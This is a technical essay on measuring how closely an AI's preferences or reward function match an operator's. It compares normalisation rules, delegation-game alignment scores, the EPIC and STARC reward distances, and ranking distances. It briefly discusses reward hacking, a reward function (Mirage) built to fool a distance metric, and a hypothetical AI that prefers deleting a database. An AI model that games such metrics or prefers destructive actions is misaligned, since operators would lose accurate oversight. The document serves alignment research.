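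His reading does suit the operator's problem better than it suits welfare economics. The distance between H's goals and A's concerns preferences, so it doesn't matter whether the two agents are equally badly off at the bottom of their rankings. We can treat 0.24 as a difference between indifference probabilities without claiming that either agent cares more. The weak point is then the choice of the two outcomes that anchor those probabilities.

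Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods also normalise utilities, though often by making each agent's utilities sum to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons for doing so:

- The results no longer depend on each agent's scale.
- Each agent's utility becomes a fraction of the most it could get.
- Each voter has an equal say.
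- A normalised utility can represent how certain an agent is to like something.
- Nobody can gain influence by reporting enormous numbers.
- Researchers can prove that a procedure achieves some fraction of the best possible total, a motive that Aziz calls somewhat "self-serving".
- Such a result also implies a guarantee that survives any change of unit.

The last of these is Aziz's own addition. If an outcome achieves 80% of the greatest possible total of normalised utility, then no other outcome would still be at least as good for everybody and better for somebody after everyone's utility from it was cut to 80%. Any such outcome would have a total, before the cut, above the greatest possible one. Multiplying one agent's utilities by a constant affects both sides of the comparison equally, so the guarantee holds in any units, but it does not hold if the zero is shifted.

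Most of these reasons support normalising in some way, but don't favour using the range over the sum. The equal-say argument doesn't apply when H is assessing A. Normalising does still protect against inflated reports, since an AI can't change its gap by multiplying the numbers it reports, but it could misreport how bad its worst outcome is.

### One more outcome reverses the order

Suppose the work could also go wrong in a way that destroys H's whole business. Call this outcome Z. On the original scales, H and A both give Z a utility of −9 and B gives it −1. So H and A are indifferent between Worst and a lottery with a 90% chance of Best and a 10% chance of Z, while B is indifferent between Worst and a lottery with an even chance of Best or Z.

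Z is now everyone's worst outcome, so it gets 0, and the other utilities move up.

| | Best | P | Q | R | Worst | Z | Mean gap from H, first five outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.024 |
| B | 1 | 0.925 | 0.575 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |

No agent's preferences between lotteries over the original five outcomes have changed. But A's average gap over those five has fallen from 0.24 to 0.024 and B's has risen from 0.14 to 0.20, so A is now the closer of the two. If the average includes Z, the gaps are 0.02 for A and 0.17 for B, and A is still closer.

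Part of this is legitimate, because B is more willing than H to risk Z. Offered an 80% chance of Best and a 20% chance of Z in place of Worst, B would accept, while H and A would refuse. But the new figures put that disagreement in the wrong place, as a gap of 0.4 at Worst and 0.375 at Q. The gap between A and H at P has also dropped from 0.4 to 0.04, even though they still disagree about P. A would take P for certain, while H would prefer a gamble with a 70% chance of Best and a 30% chance of Worst.

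Worse disasters strengthen the effect. If H and A both give Z a utility of −k, A's gap over the first five outcomes is 0.24/(1 + k). Anyone who can add a bad enough outcome on which H and A agree can therefore bring the measured gap on everyday work as close to zero as they like.

Arrow complained about this kind of sensitivity in 1951. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) recounts that he called the rule of adding up range-normalised utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding or deleting a dominated option can change the rule's ranking. An option is dominated if some alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Z is dominated, since all three agents prefer every other outcome to it.

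Gonczarowski and Segev address this by taking each agent's range only over the Pareto frontier, the set of undominated lotteries. They use this range to measure the average loss per person when a group's outcome falls short of the best available. One of their six axioms requires that removing outcomes leave the differences between the remaining ones unchanged, provided that each agent's best outcome and worst undominated outcome stay as good as before. If we replace "worst undominated" with "worst" in that condition, the axioms give ordinary range normalisation.

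Taking the range over the frontier works well for the saboteur. Before Z is added, the saboteur's mean gap from H is 0.4. If the saboteur also gives Z a utility of −9, ordinary range normalisation cuts the gap over the first five outcomes to 0.04, so the two appear to nearly agree just because both dislike total ruin. The frontier leaves out Z, which is dominated, but includes all the other outcomes, because any improvement for H among them is a loss for the saboteur. Taking the range over the frontier therefore keeps the gap at 0.4.

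The remedy gives no answer for H and A, however. Both like Best most, so Best dominates everything else and is the only point on the frontier. Each agent's range there is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Gonczarowski and Segev exclude anyone who is indifferent along the whole frontier, reasoning that such a person has no real part in the conflict over who gets what. That is reasonable for their purpose, but an operator and an AI that agree about the ideal result can still differ a great deal about everything short of it, and H wants to measure that difference.

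### Feasible outcomes or conceivable ones

An agent's worst and best outcomes can be chosen from only what can happen in the situation at hand, or from everything that could conceivably happen. Peitler and Schlag have a theorem for each option. Weakening menu independence leads to ranges over the menu, and weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to ranges over all possible alternatives.

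An example from Pearce shows the problem with scaling each agent's utility over only the available outcomes. Five kindergarten children will get either x or y. Under x, four of them receive 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four receive 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only x and y count, every child has a utility of 1 for one and 0 for the other, so x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If each healthy child's scale also includes a conceivable outcome in which that child dies, one extra toy is only a tiny fraction of the child's range, and y has the higher total.

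An example from Amartya Sen supports the other side. A polite diner may leave the last apple in the basket but take an apple when there are two, so the available options can reasonably affect how we rank them. Hausman prefers the wide set and takes the range over everything a person has conceived of. He concedes that people then come out better off if they are good at imagining misery, and worse off if they are good at imagining bliss. Dhillon and Mertens likewise assume a set wide enough to include each person's best and worst outcomes in some universal set.

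Whether A or B is closer to H can depend on which set of outcomes is used. If Z cannot happen in the job that H wants done, B is closer over the feasible set, but A is closer over the wider one. Someone choosing an AI for that one job has good reason to leave Z out, because nothing the AI chooses there can lead to it. A figure meant to describe the AI across many jobs has to use the same outcomes every time, so whoever draws up the list greatly influences the result.

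### Agents with no best, no worst, or no preferences

Some agents have no finite range to divide by. An AI that loses 0.05 for every step it takes, with no limit on the number of steps and no discounting of later ones, has no worst run. Capping runs at 1,000 steps would give it a worst run, but the size of its normalised unit would then depend on the cap chosen.

Raising the cap doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose H values n units of output at n and an AI values them at √n. With a cap of 10,000 units, their normalised utilities for 100 units are 0.01 and 0.1. With a cap of a million, they are 0.0001 and 0.01. As the cap rises, the gap at any fixed amount goes to zero, although the two agents have very different attitudes to risk. Hausman concludes that the zero-one rule requires bounded utilities, because otherwise the distance above or below any outcome is infinite for everyone.

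Bounded utilities without a best outcome are easier to scale. If an agent's utility for n units is 1 − 1/n, more is always better, but the utility never reaches 1. Brandl's *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) scales such functions by the lowest and highest values they reach or approach.

An agent that is indifferent to everything has a range of zero, and Peitler and Schlag give it a utility of 0 for every outcome. This is harmless when adding utilities, since any constant would leave the ranking of the totals unchanged, but the choice of constant changes the gap between two agents. Over the original five outcomes, the indifferent agent's mean gap from H is 0.5 if its utility is set to 0 throughout, and 0.2 if it is set to 0.5. The agent's preferences don't favour either constant, so it is better to report this case separately than to give it a number.

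### Other ways to set the unit

Four other rules take an agent's unit of utility from the distance between its mean utility and its best outcome (max-mean), the distance between its worst outcome and the mean (mean-min), the average difference between two outcomes picked at random (mean difference), or the variance. The max-mean distance is what an agent that knew nothing about its own preferences, and so chose at random, would gain by learning them.

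The table compares the rules on four conditions taken from work on a single agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is its own.

| Rule | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min (range) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max-mean | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-min | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No | No |
| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | No |

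Reflection requires that reversing an agent's preferences not change the size of its unit. A's mean utility is 0.74, so its distance from mean to best is 0.26. Reversing A's preferences changes that distance to 0.74, but the distance from worst to best stays 1.

The cloning condition concerns outcomes between which every agent is indifferent, such as Q with the report in a blue folder and Q with the report in a red one. Listing both generally changes the mean and spread of an agent's utilities but not the highest and lowest, so scaling from worst to best keeps the same unit. The average gap still changes because it counts Q twice. A's gap rises from 0.24 to about 0.27, and B's from 0.14 to 0.175.

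The two irrelevance conditions deal with events that nobody cares about. Suppose a fair coin lands before the AI acts. The AI can now plan one of five outcomes for heads and one for tails, which makes 25 plans. The best plan aims for Best both times and the worst aims for Worst both times, so the range is still 1. The mean doesn't change. The variance halves for every agent, so their units keep the same proportions. The mean difference, however, can shrink by a different proportion for each agent. Over the five outcomes it is 0.32 for both H and A, if the same outcome may come up twice, but over the 25 plans it is 0.24 for H and about 0.26 for A.

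Strong irrelevance adds another possible event that does matter. The variance then has one part from the coin and another from that event, and the coin shrinks only its own part. How much an agent's total variance falls depends on how much it cares about each, so the units no longer keep their proportions. The best plan still does the best thing in every case, and splitting a case into two identical halves doesn't change its value.

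Range normalisation satisfies all four conditions because it depends only on the two ends of the scale, which clones and coin tosses don't change. This dependence also means that a single outcome like Z can change every other number on the scale, and none of the four conditions restricts what happens when someone adds a new worst outcome.

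## Scaling by spread and measuring a distance

An agent's unit of utility can come from all its outcomes instead of just the best and the worst. Variance normalisation subtracts the agent's mean utility from each of its utilities and divides by the standard deviation:

v(x) = [u(x) − mean of u] / [standard deviation of u]

The variance is the average squared distance between u and its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Normalising by the standard deviation gives the same result for every utility function that represents the agent's preferences, as range normalisation does. But unlike range normalisation, it needs a weight for every outcome, because the mean and the variance are weighted averages.

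If all five outcomes have equal weight, H has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.316. The figures are 0.74 and 0.372 for A, and 0.5 and 0.386 for B. This gives the following normalised utilities:

| | Best | P | Q | R | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.58 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −1.99 |
| B | 1.30 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0 | −1.30 |

Range normalisation gave all three agents the same value at Best and the same value at Worst, so they could differ only on the outcomes in between. With scaling by spread, they also differ at Best and Worst.

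### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the main argument for this rule in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They consider a person who is unsure which of several moral theories is correct and wants to choose the option with the highest expected value across them. Each theory scores the options in its own unit, so this person has the same problem as someone who wants to add different people's utilities. They think a good rule gives every theory an "equal say".

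Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make that idea precise in two ways. The first leads to equal ranges, equal variances or equal average distances from the median option, depending on what else we assume. The second leads to equal variances or equal average differences between pairs of options. Only equal variance follows from both, and they think it rests on the most natural assumptions in each case. Their conclusion is tentative, and they accept that different assumptions support different rules. A collaborator was less satisfied, and wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the joint work had "in a certain sense" failed.

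Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that variance normalisation sometimes prescribes a sequence of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible. This is a problem for anyone who makes decisions by adding up normalised utilities, but not for H, who only wants to measure a gap. The argument for an equal say is also irrelevant to H, who isn't trying to be fair to A. For H, the case for variance normalisation has to rest on how well the resulting gap measures disagreement.

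### From two utility functions to one number

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give a general recipe for such a gap. In a delegation game, several operators each hand their decisions to an AI of their own, and the AIs then interact. To measure how close each AI's preferences are to its operator's, the recipe uses two functions:

- A shift c picks out a reference level of u and moves with it, so that c(au + b) = a·c(u) + b. The mean is one example.
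- A norm m measures the size of a list of numbers. Only a list of zeros has size 0, doubling every number doubles the size, and the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes.

The normalised utility function is

ν(u) = [u − c(u)] / m(u − c(u))

or 0 everywhere if the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. The alignment between H and A is then

1 − ½ m(ν(U_H) − ν(U_A))

Each normalised function has size 1, so the size of their difference lies between 0 and 2, and alignment lies between 0 and 1.

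If c is the mean and m is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value), the recipe amounts to variance normalisation followed by a distance. Write h and a for the two agents' normalised utilities. The mean of h² is 1, and so is the mean of a². The mean of h × a is the correlation between the agents' utilities, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. Therefore:

mean of (h − a)² = 1 + 1 − 2ρ

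m(h − a) = √(2 − 2ρ)

alignment = 1 − ½√(2 − 2ρ) = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2)

For H and A, the table gives ρ = (1.58 × 0.70 + 1.58 × 1.99)/5 = 0.850. For H and B, ρ is 0.819. The alignment scores are 0.726 for A and 0.699 for B, so A is now closer to H, whereas B was closer under range normalisation. An AI whose utilities have no correlation with H's would still score 0.293, so these scores can't be read as percentages of agreement.

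Changing the shift is enough to reverse which of A and B is closer to H. On the original scales, A's utilities for P, Q and R are all 0.4 higher than H's. Because these differences are equal, subtracting each agent's mean removes much of them. A is then 0.16 higher than H at P, Q and R and 0.24 lower at Best and Worst, and the mean squared gap falls from 0.096 to 0.038. B overrates P and underrates Q by the same amount, so B's mean equals H's and its mean squared gap stays at 0.049. Range normalisation sets each agent's zero at Worst, and variance normalisation sets it at the agent's mean. Neither choice is more correct, since an agent's zero is arbitrary.

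Sourbut and colleagues give a reason to avoid one version of range normalisation. They want alignment to be 0 only when two agents have exactly opposite preferences. To guarantee this, they require a strictly convex norm, which means that the average of two different lists of size 1 always has a size below 1. The root mean square meets this condition, but the largest absolute value does not. If we use the largest absolute value as the norm and the midpoint between an agent's best and worst utilities as the shift, every agent's scale runs from −1 to 1. H's saboteur then scores 0, as it should. However, an agent that likes Best least and is indifferent between the other four outcomes also scores 0, even though it agrees with H that P, Q and R are at least as good as Worst. With the root mean square, that agent scores 0.054.

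This matters for telling apart agents that strongly oppose H, but A and B both agree with H about a great deal. With the largest value as the norm, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.65, so the recipe can put A and B in either order, depending on the shift and norm we choose.

### Which outcomes count, and for how much

The result also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose five different people could file the report in R, and we list R five times, once for each person, even though none of the agents cares who files it. With nine equally weighted outcomes, A's correlation with H falls from 0.850 to 0.817, while B's stays at 0.819, so B becomes closer to H. With only four entries for R, A would still be closer, with a correlation of 0.822.

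B's correlation doesn't change because R is exactly at B's mean and H's mean, so extra copies add nothing to the spread of either agent's utilities or to the way they vary together. R is above A's mean, so each copy pulls that mean up towards 0.9, which leaves Worst further below it and makes A's utilities more lopsided than H's. This is the practical effect of failing the cloning condition, which range normalisation satisfies. Equal weights give more weight to whatever the list describes in more detail, so they aren't neutral.

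We could instead weight outcomes by how often we expect them to occur. If H expects an AI always to return a partial result, then P, Q and R share all the weight. H and A are each indifferent between these three outcomes, so both utilities have zero variance and the correlation is undefined. The recipe gives both agents a normalised utility of 0 everywhere, and hence an alignment of 1. Yet they still disagree about when to give up P for a gamble between Best and Worst. The measure leaves this out because all of their disagreement involves Best and Worst, which have no weight.

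Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that every outcome has a positive weight, a condition called full support. They considered giving weight only to the outcomes that self-interested agents would end up with, but these depend partly on how capable the agents are, so the measure would mix up what an AI wants with how good it is at getting it. They also argue that what eventually happens doesn't change how far two agents' preferences disagree, and that usually nobody knows in advance what the agents will do. Full support guarantees that alignment is 1 only if the two agents have identical preferences.

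Full support is a weak requirement, however, since the weights can be as small as we like. If Best and Worst each have a weight of one in a million and P, Q and R share the rest equally, the correlation with H is 0.78 for A and less than 0.01 for B. The requirement rules out ignoring a disagreement entirely, but it doesn't determine how much each disagreement should count.

Weights have one advantage over range normalisation, in that they let an unlikely disaster count for less than a likely one. H and A give Z, the outcome that destroys H's business, a utility of −9, and B gives it −1. Adding Z changes the range by the same amount however improbable Z is. The next table shows the correlations with H when Z has various weights and the original five outcomes share the remaining weight equally.

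| Weight of Z | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.999 | 0.879 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.851 | 0.817 |

Z makes almost no difference at one in 100,000 but still makes a large one at one in 1,000, because the variance squares each outcome's distance from the mean.

The scale can be set afresh for each decision or once for all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set it once, over all the options the person might ever face, weighted by the prior probability of facing them. They show that any rule of this statistical kind, if applied separately to each decision, can recommend x over y, y over z, and z over x. This gives an operator a reason to use one fixed set of weights for all the jobs an AI may do.

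*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) makes the weights part of the definition by defining alignment as the correlation between two agents' objectives under a declared probability distribution. Both variances must be above zero, so agents that are indifferent to everything need some other measure. Farzulla also warns that two simulated agents may be labelled as opposed even though their objectives are not negatively correlated over the states that can actually occur. In the paper's accompanying simulations, changing the states used for the comparison changed the conclusions about opposed agents.

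### Rewards for each step

Reinforcement learning assigns a reward to each step rather than a utility to each complete outcome. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward discounted by a further factor of γ < 1. The return serves as the utility here, since a better policy is one with a higher expected return.

This gives us more ways to write down the same preferences. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Suppose Φ is 5 when a draft of the report exists and 0 otherwise. The AI gets a bonus of 5γ when it produces the draft and loses 5 when it leaves that state. If it leaves one step later, the discounted loss cancels the bonus. Over a long run, everything cancels except −Φ for the starting state, so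 potential shaping shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. But it can change the reward at every step, so comparing rewards directly could show a large gap between two reward functions that favour the same policies.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that avoids this problem, called EPIC. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version:

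C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the first term, but −R(s, A, S′) adds it back, and the Φ(s′) terms cancel in the same way. EPIC then computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard versions. This distance is 1 minus the alignment formula we derived for H and A.

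EPIC also needs weights, but over steps instead of outcomes. Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights matters in a maze where a simulated object has to get round a wall to a goal. They took the weights from an agent that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. For reward functions produced by four ordinary learning methods, the choice of weights changed the distances from the true reward by a factor of less than two and did not change their order.

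They also designed a reward function, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. The random agent and the expert almost never visited that spot, so Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017 with the random agent's weights and 0.00005 with the expert's, compared with 0.397 with the mixture. With the random agent's weights, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the four learned functions did. Yet an agent trained on Mirage got an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

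### What EPIC lacks and STARC adds

A distance between reward functions is useful to an operator if it predicts how much the operator could lose. Suppose an AI switches from one policy to another that is at least as good according to its learned reward. The switch may lower the true return, and that loss is a form of regret. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, ask for two guarantees about it, both measured against the difference between the highest and lowest true returns that any policy can achieve:

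- A distance d is sound if the regret from such a switch is never more than U × d × (highest return − lowest return), for some constant U.
- It is complete if some such switch always has a regret of at least L × d × (highest return − lowest return), for some positive constant L.

A small distance ensures a small loss if the measure is sound, and a large distance means a large loss is possible if the measure is complete.

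Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. Gleave and colleagues had proved a limit on regret, but it depends on the overall size of the reward function, which can be huge even when all policies do about equally well. A loss far below that limit could therefore still be most of the difference between the best and worst policies. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank all policies identically.

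Their alternative is a family of measures called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which work in three steps. The first, canonicalisation, is a linear operation that gives two reward functions the same result exactly when they differ only in ways, other than scale, that don't affect the ranking of policies. The second divides each result by a norm to remove the scale, and the third measures the distance between the rescaled results.

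Besides potential shaping, canonicalisation has to remove differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states. If an action leads to success or failure with equal probability, paying 2 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as paying 1 either way. No policy can take advantage of the difference. One formula that removes both kinds of difference is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average over S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

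Here S′ is the next state that the environment produces after action a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.

Every STARC measure is sound and complete, and gives a distance of 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. This agreement is slightly weaker than having identical preferences over lotteries. An agent that gets 2 for success and 0 for failure would choose a successful run over a failed one, and an agent that gets 1 either way would be indifferent, but they rank policies identically only because the environment never offers that choice.

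Skalse and colleagues then tested 223 measures on randomly generated tasks with 32 states and four actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they checked how well each measure correlated with the regret from following the best policy for the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a later variant that accounts for how the environment works. A STARC measure with the same norms as EPIC and DARD reached 0.856, and using average absolute values instead of squares raised this to 0.873. With other choices held fixed, STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons. The norm could matter even more, since one change of norms cut the correlation for EPIC's canonicalisation from 0.778 to 0.052.

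Estimates are less reliable in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to four others:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random potential shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward that adds a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

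The order is right, but the first distance should be 0. The estimate is probably too high because it adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. An operator could use such figures to rank several AIs, but could not conclude from a score of 0.9 that an AI's goals are wrong.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete measures agree up to constant factors, and they describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between reward functions. But constant factors can change which of two AIs is closer. Two STARC measures, which both have the guarantees, give different results in the worked example. We can treat the example as a task with one state and five actions, one for each outcome, where a policy is a lottery over the five. In the first measure, V comes from acting at random, so canonicalisation subtracts the agent's mean utility.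 Using the root mean square for both the scale and the distance then gives the correlation result, with A closer. In the second, V comes from always choosing Worst, so canonicalisation subtracts the utility of Worst. Dividing by the range and averaging the absolute differences gives distances in the same proportion as the earlier 0.24 and 0.14, with B closer.

Later work covers cases where the operator's reward function is unknown and has to be inferred from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this inference assumes some link between what people want and what they do, and that every realistic assumption is partly wrong. They use STARC to analyse when a small mistake about that link leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. An error in an inferred H would affect the measured distance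 from A to H, in addition to the effect of the choice of weights and norm.

### Why the units return when there are several operators

The delegation-games recipe also limits how much an operator can lose. Suppose A picks one option when H would have preferred another, and A finds its own choice at least as good. Let d be the size of the difference between their normalised utilities. At any single outcome, the two can differ by at most K × d, where K depends on the norm and the number of outcomes. H's normalised loss is therefore at most 2Kd, since the agents may differ by Kd at each of the two options. Because d is 2 × (1 − alignment), H's loss is at most

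4K × M × (1 − alignment)

where M is H's magnitude, the number that we divided by when we normalised H's utilities.

If we weight the five outcomes equally and use the mean as the shift and the root mean square as the norm, K is 2 and H's magnitude is 0.316. H can therefore lose at most 0.69 of the distance from Worst to Best by relying on A, and at most 0.76 by relying on B. Both limits are loose. We express the loss on H's own scale, so the limits don't require a unit that H shares with either AI.

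With n operators, Sourbut and colleagues limit the loss in the operators' average utility. Let s* be the outcome with the highest average for the operators, and σ what the AIs actually bring about. For operator i, with magnitude Mᵢ, and its AI, with utility function uᵢ and magnitude mᵢ, the average loss is at most

(1/n) × sum of (Mᵢ/mᵢ) × [uᵢ(s*) − uᵢ(σ)] + (4K/n) × sum of Mᵢ × (1 − alignmentᵢ)

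The first sum is what the AIs themselves miss out on, with each AI's shortfall converted to its operator's scale. The second is the loss from AIs having different goals from their operators. The paper's main theorem splits the first sum into losses from poor individual choices and losses from failures to cooperate. The losses from failures to cooperate can be severe even if every AI has exactly its operator's goals and chooses well for itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

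The magnitudes matter even when alignment and cooperation are perfect. Suppose two operators' AIs must jointly choose x or y. The first operator has utilities of 3 for x and 0 for y, and the second has 0 and 1. The first operator's AI has utilities of 1 and 0, and the second's has 0 and 2. Each AI has the same preferences as its operator, so both alignment scores are 1. If the AIs cooperate perfectly and maximise their own total, they choose y, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The operators then get an average utility of 0.5, whereas x would have given them 1.5. The formula gives ½ × [3 × (1 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 2)] = 1, which equals the loss.

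Comparing one AI with one operator doesn't require the units that normalisation discarded, but averaging over several operators does, because the result depends on how much one operator's gain counts against another's loss. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfect alignment and perfect cooperation guarantee only that no other outcome would be better for one operator without being worse for another. To guarantee the highest average, Mᵢ/mᵢ must also be the same for every pair. But the operators' preferences don't determine their magnitudes, so we can apply the theorem only after deciding how the operators' units compare.

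Sourbut and colleagues built that decision into the paper's experiments. They generated random games, drawing each operator's magnitude from between 0.5 and 1.5. They varied one of four measures at a time and held the other three at 0.9. The measures were alignment and capability for each AI, and alignment and capability for the AIs as a group. At each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each, and averaged the operators' utility over the results that AIs with those scores could produce.

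The operators did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in further runs with up to 1,000 outcomes. The limits on the operators' loss became looser in these runs, as expected, because K grows with the number of outcomes. In a separate set of 100,000 simulated games, operators could lose out when the ratios Mᵢ/mᵢ were unequal, even if the AIs were perfectly aligned and achieved the most they could by their own standards.

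These results show that the measures behave as the theorems predict when everyone's utilities are known and on one scale. They don't show whether the scores can be obtained for real operators. Another experiment estimated the four measures from samples of outcomes and utilities. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, but each sample already included the operators' utilities.

Correlation had more mixed success as a predictor in Farzulla's simulations. When learning agents competed over a shared resource, a higher correlation between their targets reduced the reward they lost through poor coordination. Farzulla detected no such benefit when each agent's results were separate from the others'. A score that combined correlation with the size of the stakes and the amount of missing information predicted the losses less well than a model that treated the three as independent effects.

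## Comparing how the two agents rank outcomes

Which AI looks closer to H has depended on how we scale the agents' utilities. Comparing rankings avoids that choice, because no change of unit or zero affects a ranking. One definition of this kind counts A as aligned with H if, for all outcomes x and y,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

The intention is that A should follow H's preferences wherever H has any, and may rank outcomes as it likes where H is indifferent. But the formula doesn't give A that freedom. If H is indifferent between x and y, then U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) and U_H(y) ≤ U_H(x) are both true, so A must satisfy the matching inequality in both directions and be indifferent too. The formula is also too lenient elsewhere. Where H strictly prefers y, it lets A be indifferent, so an AI that cares about nothing passes. Using strict preference fixes both faults:

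U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y).

A ranks the five outcomes exactly as H does, including ties, so it passes both the original formula and the repaired one. B prefers P to R and R to Q, while H is indifferent among the three, so B fails the original formula but passes the repaired one.

Research on reinforcement learning often uses a third test. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise, so a tie under either function does not count as a conflict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this as the canonical definition. The table applies all three tests to single outcomes.

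| Compared with H | Original formula | Strict version | No strict reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| B | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| An AI indifferent to everything | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The saboteur, with utilities 1 − H | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A also meets the "functionally aligned" criterion of Masters and colleagues, but B doesn't, because it has strict preferences where H has none.

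### Counting disagreements

We can measure how much the two agents' rankings differ by counting the pairs of outcomes that they rank in opposite orders. This count is Kendall's distance, and dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the share of pairs that are reversed. *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2022) describes the standard extension to ties, which amounts to counting half a reversal when one agent is indifferent between two outcomes and the other isn't.

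Five outcomes make ten pairs. A's distance from H is 0. B has a strict preference in three pairs where H is indifferent, and each counts as half a reversal, so B's distance is 1.5 reversals, or 15%. The indifferent AI's distance is 35% and the saboteur's is 70%. If we count only strict reversals, A and B are both at distance 0, so the measure can't distinguish them.

Suppose H wants a report filed early in the week and a database left intact. H's utilities are 1 for filing on Monday, 0.99 for Tuesday, 0.98 for Wednesday and 0 for deleting the database. Two AIs, C and D, share H's ranking except that C prefers Tuesday to Monday and D would rather delete the database than file on Wednesday. Each reverses one pair out of six, so both disagree with H on about 17% of pairs. But the outcomes C swaps differ by only 0.01 on H's scale, while those D swaps differ by 0.98.

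Percentile ranks don't help distinguish C from D. An outcome's percentile rank is the percentage of outcomes that the agent ranks no higher than it. H gives the four outcomes percentile ranks of 100, 75, 50 and 25. C and D each move two outcomes by 25 points, so each differs from H by an average of 12.5 points per outcome.

Both measures also depend on how we list the outcomes. If we split Monday into four outcomes by time of day, which nobody cares about, C has four reversed pairs out of 21 and D has one. Tuesday's percentile rank for C now differs from H's by 57 points instead of 25. If we instead split the deletion into four outcomes by method, D has four reversed pairs and C has one.

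Weighting outcomes by their probability can make the comparison worse. If the deletion has a probability of one in a thousand, the three days share the rest equally, and both percentile ranks and averages use these weights, then C's average difference from H is about 22 points and D's is about 0.07. D looks over 300 times closer to H because moving Wednesday below such an improbable outcome hardly changes Wednesday's percentile rank.

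Nishimura and Ok object instead that Kendall's distance ignores where in the ranking a reversal occurs. With five options in strict order, reversing the top two changes what an agent would choose from eight menus. Reversing the bottom two changes the choice from only one menu, which contains just those two. Under Kendall's distance with four options, an agent that swaps the second-best and the worst is as far from the original ranking as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

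Their alternative, the top-difference measure, is the number of options in each menu that one agent would be willing to choose and the other wouldn't, added up over all menus. In the five-option example, it is 16 for the swap at the top and 2 for the swap at the bottom. A still has a distance of 0 from H, and B has a distance of 10, out of a maximum of 70 for five outcomes.

This distance is a sensible way to predict how often two people will choose differently if every menu is equally likely, but it doesn't suit H's comparison of C and D. C's distance from H is 8 and D's is 2, so D looks four times closer even though it would delete the database. Nishimura and Ok also allow weights on the options, and a weight of 8 on the deletion and 1 on each day would put D further away, at 9 against C's 8. But we can't derive the weight of 8 from H's ranking alone.

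### Sure outcomes or lotteries

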